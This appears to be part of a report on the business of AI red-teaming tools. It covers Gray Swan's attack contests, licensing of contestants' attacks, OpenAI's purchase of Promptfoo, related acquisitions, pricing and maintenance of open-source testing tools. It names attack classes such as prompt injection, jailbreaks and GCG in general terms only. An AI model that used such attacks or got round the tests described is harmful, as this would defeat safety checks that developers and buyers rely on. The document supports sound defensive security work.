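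Contest results also depend on who takes part and what they choose to attack. Only 1,179 of the November contestants broke anything. In the earlier contest, Gray Swan hid the models' names so that reputation wouldn't influence which ones people attacked, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. A few people still had a large influence. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked across several models and scenarios with only small changes, and four of the families each came from a single person. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. If the best contestants skip a round, models could look safer without having changed.

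Under the Arena terms that Gray Swan used in 2025, contestants gave the company and its partners an irrevocable, worldwide licence to use and share their entries for any purpose, which would cover training a model or improving a commercial testing product. The terms did not describe the licence as exclusive, so contestants could probably still publish their own attacks once the contest rules allowed it. Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* rules for a 2025 contest required them to wait until 30 days after the event. The relaunched Arena may have different terms.

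In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received all the attacks, so they are the outsiders best placed to check the results. A small company that builds an assistant on one of the tested models has the public software and the 95 attacks. It can ask Gray Swan to run the rest, but a score alone would give it little to train against.

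Gray Swan could help such companies by publishing each contest's attacks after the developers have retrained or retired the hosted models. Some of those attacks would still work on newer models, so Gray Swan would have to retest them before publishing. Old copies of open-weight models would remain exposed.

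## Who pays for testing tools

Every testing tool, including the free ones, costs money to build and maintain. Developers need salaries, and a tool that writes new attacks also has to run a language model. The funding source strongly affects which parts of a tool its owner publishes.

### How owners make or save money

Large companies can give a tool away because they earn money elsewhere. Promptfoo's *Top Open Source AI Red-Teaming and Fuzzing Tools in 2025* notes that Microsoft has built PyRIT into Azure AI Foundry, its paid platform for AI applications. NVIDIA sells chips that run AI models, so it probably benefits when garak makes companies more confident about running their own models. Outsiders who use a free tool may also report bugs or contribute code. These companies can publish almost everything, though they have a reason to withhold attacks that still work on their own products.

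An open-core company publishes enough of its software to attract developers and hopes that their employers will pay for the rest. It usually holds back features that only large organisations need, such as shared dashboards and control over which staff see the results. Attackers have little use for these features, so withholding them does almost nothing to prevent misuse.

A hosted service charges by the month or by the amount of testing. Its owner keeps the code private because a customer who had it could stop paying. A company that sells downloadable software, as Fortra does with Cobalt Strike, has to rely on licence keys instead. Consultancies sell their experts' time, so publishing a tool loses them few sales and advertises their skill. They have more reason to hide their newest methods from competitors. Gray Swan also sells testing, and its Arena contests bring in new attacks from outsiders.

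Some makers publish their code but forbid commercial use unless the user pays or gets permission. OpenHunterAI's makers released it in September 2026 under a noncommercial licence, after dropping a plan to build a startup around it. Such a licence lets the makers sell commercial rights later, although they would need the agreement of anyone else who had contributed code. It suits students and academic researchers. Criminals can ignore the terms, but a consultancy needs a separate agreement to use the tool in paid work, and a company that wants to test its own product has to check how the licence defines commercial use.

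### Promptfoo before the purchase

Ian Webster started Promptfoo while leading the language-model engineering team at Discord, a chat service with 200 million users. Existing security scanners couldn't test whether a chatbot was vulnerable to prompt injection or would promise customers things it had no authority to give. Webster worked nights and weekends to write a tool that could, then published it, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*.

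Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded a company around the tool in 2024, with $5 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several individual investors. In July 2025 they raised another $18.4 million in a round led by Insight Partners. That round reportedly valued the company at $86 million, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*.

At the time of the 2025 round, Promptfoo said that more than 125,000 developers used the free tool and over 30 Fortune 500 companies ran the paid platform. In March 2026, Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that 350,000 developers had used it, 130,000 were active each month, and teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on it. A quarter of the Fortune 500 is 125 companies, about four times the number on the paid platform eight months earlier. Some of that difference may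 be growth, but many of those companies were probably using only the free edition. All these counts come from Promptfoo, which had 23 staff when it agreed to the sale.

### What OpenAI promised and what has happened since

OpenAI announced its purchase of Promptfoo on 9 March 2026 without disclosing the price. OpenAI (2026) said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and would continue building the open-source project. The Next Web reports a further pledge to keep the current licence. Promptfoo's founders promised in their statement to support other companies' models, but OpenAI's announcement did not include that promise. A notice dated 16 March on the project's page said Promptfoo had joined OpenAI.

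Eight months later, these promises had held up on the points outsiders can check. The code still had its MIT licence on 9 November, and developers had changed it that day. The latest release, 0.125.1, came out on 25 October, according to Agent Security Index. The documentation still explained how to use a model from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, to grade results.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep Promptfoo working. On 3 June, OpenAI (2026) told customers that it was winding down Evals, its own product for testing AI applications, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* gave 30 November as the scheduled shutdown date. Customers who had built tests in Evals had to recreate them by hand, so OpenAI would annoy many of its users if it neglected Promptfoo.

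None of this binds OpenAI for long, since it could stop publishing new versions or release them on stricter terms. Eight months is also a short time to judge a promise about a product's future.

### The limit of 10,000 probes

Promptfoo's free edition allows 10,000 probes a month, where a probe is one request to the system under test. That is enough to try 200 goals 50 times each. A broad scan may need more, since a single garak run could send up to 20,000 prompts in 2025, according to Promptfoo.

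Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* explains that some tests need a language model to write attacks and grade the replies, which costs the company money. This is true of the hosted tests, but it doesn't fully explain the usage limit. According to Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference*, the limit counts requests to the user's own system, not the calls for writing and grading. It applies even to people who run everything on their own models, where Promptfoo doesn't pay for any model.

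So the limit also seems to separate free users from paying ones, who can buy more probes. It may not be very strict. A user who reaches it sees a warning or, in some cases, an error that blocks further use of Promptfoo's hosted models. The licence allows changes, so someone could probably remove the counter from their own copy, but they would still need their own source of attacks.

### When an AI developer owns the tool that tests its rivals

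Developers at Anthropic and Google have used Promptfoo, according to its website, and many companies use it to decide which AI company's model to buy. OpenAI now owns Promptfoo and can influence those decisions through it. Before the purchase, Promptfoo's guide to open-source tools listed "unbiased evaluations" among the benefits of testing by a third party, but Promptfoo is no longer a third party for buyers comparing OpenAI's models with another company's.

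Promptfoo's results could favour OpenAI's models even if OpenAI didn't cheat. Its developers can run every new Promptfoo attack on their own models before publishing it, and train against the ones that work. Rivals would see the attack only after that. The grader could also introduce bias. TinyFish, an AI company, points out that Promptfoo's default grader runs on GPT-5, and a GPT model might overlook failures it is prone to itself.

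The open licence helps with part of this problem. Anyone can read the public code, compare it with versions from before the purchase and replace the grader. A sceptical buyer could save a few hundred replies from several companies' models and score them with two graders, one made by OpenAI and one not. If the OpenAI grader flagged 5% of the replies from GPT models and the other flagged 10%, but their results matched for the other companies' models, the buyer would have good reason to check by hand the replies they scored differently.

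The licence helps much less with the parts that run on Promptfoo's servers. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* lists the tests that don't work without those servers, including tests for indirect prompt injection, harmful content and bias, as well as nine attack strategies, several of them jailbreaks. Users can see the attacks that the servers send back, but not how the servers select them. The owner could improve or weaken those attacks without changing the public code, so comparing versions of that code wouldn't reveal the change.

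A fork has the same weakness. Its developers could copy the public program, but they would have to depend on OpenAI's servers or write replacements for the hosted tests. Some replacements would be fairly easy to write, since GCG and a few other strategies come from published research. TinyFish adds that copying the code doesn't give a fork Promptfoo's 248 contributors or its large corporate users.

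Promptfoo's hosted service can also expose confidential data. By default, it receives a description of the application, the user's email address, the prompts sent to the application and its replies. Because OpenAI owns Promptfoo, a company testing an unreleased product could be sending a list of successful attacks to a competitor. Users can avoid some of this by supplying their own models, but the setting Promptfoo recommends first is an OpenAI key, which still sends the material to OpenAI. To run every test without sending any data out, a company has to buy the on-premise edition.

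Promptfoo's project page described the tool as private because "LLM evals run 100% locally". That statement is about ordinary evaluations, which compare a model's answers with what the developer wanted, but a reader could easily assume it covers red teaming too.

Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* argues that the main danger to Promptfoo is commercial. Security and purchasing staff at companies that use several AI models now have a reason to choose a testing tool that no model developer owns, even if OpenAI has never biased a test. TinyFish said that OpenAI had not announced any separation between the people who run the open project and those who sell Frontier. Publishing a rule that separates them would be an easy way to reassure buyers.

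Microsoft, NVIDIA and Tencent have the same conflict of interest as OpenAI, since they also develop AI models and publish testing tools. The conflict matters less for NVIDIA's garak, because anyone can read its standard probes and run them without sending results to NVIDIA.

### SPLX, Enkrypt AI and Dreadnode

Larger companies have also been buying the firms that sell AI testing. Agent Security Index compares six commercial platforms, and three of them have been sold or are about to be:

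- The cloud security company Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX on 3 November 2025.
- Anaconda, which distributes software for data science, announced its purchase of Enkrypt AI on 4 August 2026.
- CrowdStrike announced on 2 November 2026 that it had agreed to buy Dreadnode, whose platform runs more than 100 known attack methods against AI models and agents.

CrowdStrike did not disclose what it is paying for Dreadnode. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that put the price at $95 million, mostly in cash, with some stock that CrowdStrike will hand over in stages. The companies expect to complete the deal by the end of January 2027.

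Three weeks later CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler as well, for $43.9 billion in stock. *CrowdStrike To Acquire Zscaler In $43.9B Blockbuster Cybersecurity Deal* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the companies expect to close the deal between August 2027 and January 2028. If both deals go through, SPLX and Dreadnode will have the same owner, which could merge them or drop one. Of the six platforms, only Mindgard, Adversa AI and Gray Swan would still be independent.

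Security companies like CrowdStrike have a different conflict of interest from OpenAI's. They don't sell a leading AI model that competes with the ones they test, but they do sell protection, and a test that finds many problems helps them sell it. CrowdStrike, for example, announced new features for guarding AI agents alongside the Dreadnode deal. Enkrypt AI, Adversa AI and Gray Swan also sell both testing and protection. A customer can reduce the risk of biased results by asking for the full record of each successful attack and having someone else confirm that the proposed product stops it.

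### Published prices

Few companies publish what they charge.

| Company | Free option | Published monthly prices |
|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI | Explore plan | $149 and $1,499, with larger plans by quote |
| Confident AI | Free plan, and the open-source tool DeepTeam | $200 and $2,000, with larger plans by quote |
| Promptfoo | Up to 10,000 probes a month | None, by quote only |
| Dreadnode | None listed | None, by quote only |
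| Mindgard, SPLX, Adversa AI, Gray Swan | None listed, apart from Gray Swan's public Arena | None |

The two sets of prices aren't directly comparable, and neither shows what a customer would pay for red teaming alone. Confident AI mainly charges for evaluating and monitoring AI applications, and the extra features in its $2,000 plan are largely for managing teams and data. The Enkrypt AI platform combines attacks with filters that protect a running agent.

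### Do free tools destroy the market for paid testing?

Someone who can download garak for free has little reason to pay for a basic scan. That could leave too little money for companies that do more careful work.

The investments and purchases count against the strong version of this claim. Investors put $18.4 million into Promptfoo in 2025, when it was giving away its main tool and competing with free programs from Microsoft and NVIDIA. CrowdStrike reportedly agreed to pay $95 million for Dreadnode when at least ten free tools were available. These sums reflect what investors and acquirers expected to gain, which may include skilled staff, and are weak evidence of how much customers were paying.

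Free tools have probably pushed the price of basic scanning close to zero while leaving room to charge for services around it. Sacra's *Garak Pressures Promptfoo's Free Tier* argues that Promptfoo has to earn its money from team features, managed operation and continuous monitoring, because running the attacks is no longer enough. Promptfoo's price list fits this, since the free edition includes vulnerability scanning and red teaming, and most of the paid additions help organisations manage the work.

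OpenHunterAI's makers gave up on a business, but startup plans fail for many reasons, so this doesn't show that free competitors were to blame. Comparisons of current products, on the other hand, can understate any harm from free competitors because they leave out companies that failed. A proper test would need prices for similar work over several years, and most of these companies keep their prices private.

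Free testing tools may hurt consultancies less than they hurt companies that sell scanners. A free tool can send the prompts, but the client still needs someone to decide what to attack and which findings matter. Free tools could even lower consultancies' costs.

### Does paid testing keep free tools maintained?

Open-core companies often say that paying customers support the free edition. The GitHub records of the ten open-source tools in the Agent Security Index comparison, as of 9 November 2026, allow a rough check of that claim.

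| Tool | Main backer | Paid product built around it? | Latest release | Latest change to the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Yes | 25 October 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Giskard | Giskard | Yes | 25 October 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| DeepTeam | Confident AI | Yes | 12 November 2025 | 23 October 2026 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Part of Azure AI Foundry | 4 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
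| garak | NVIDIA | No | 16 October 2026 | 6 November 2026 |
| A.I.G | Tencent | No | 5 November 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| Inspect | UK government | No | 7 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich | No | 27 October 2025 | 2 June 2026 |
| FuzzyAI | CyberArk | No | None | 6 February 2026 |
| promptmap | None listed | No | None | 1 December 2025 |

All four tools with a commercial product around them had changed within the previous three weeks, compared with three of the other six. This fits the claim, but garak, A.I.G and Inspect show that a free tool can also stay active with other funding. FuzzyAI has gone unmaintained even though its backer, CyberArk, is an established security company that could afford to maintain it. Maintenance seems to depend on whether the owner still has a use for the tool.

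Frequent code changes don't always mean better tests. One change to Promptfoo's code in March only updated the wording of the announcement about joining OpenAI. DeepTeam's developers were still editing its code in October but hadn't published a GitHub release in almost a year. The public record also leaves out the attacks that run on Promptfoo's servers, which could be improving quickly or not at all.

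Paid testing can also give an owner a reason to end the free version, as ThreatBook did when it moved CyberStrikeAI to a closed edition. An open-core company needs a free tool that is good enough to attract users but limited enough that some will pay for more. If the company already has enough customers, or a larger company buys it for its staff and technology, the owner has less reason to keep the free tool.
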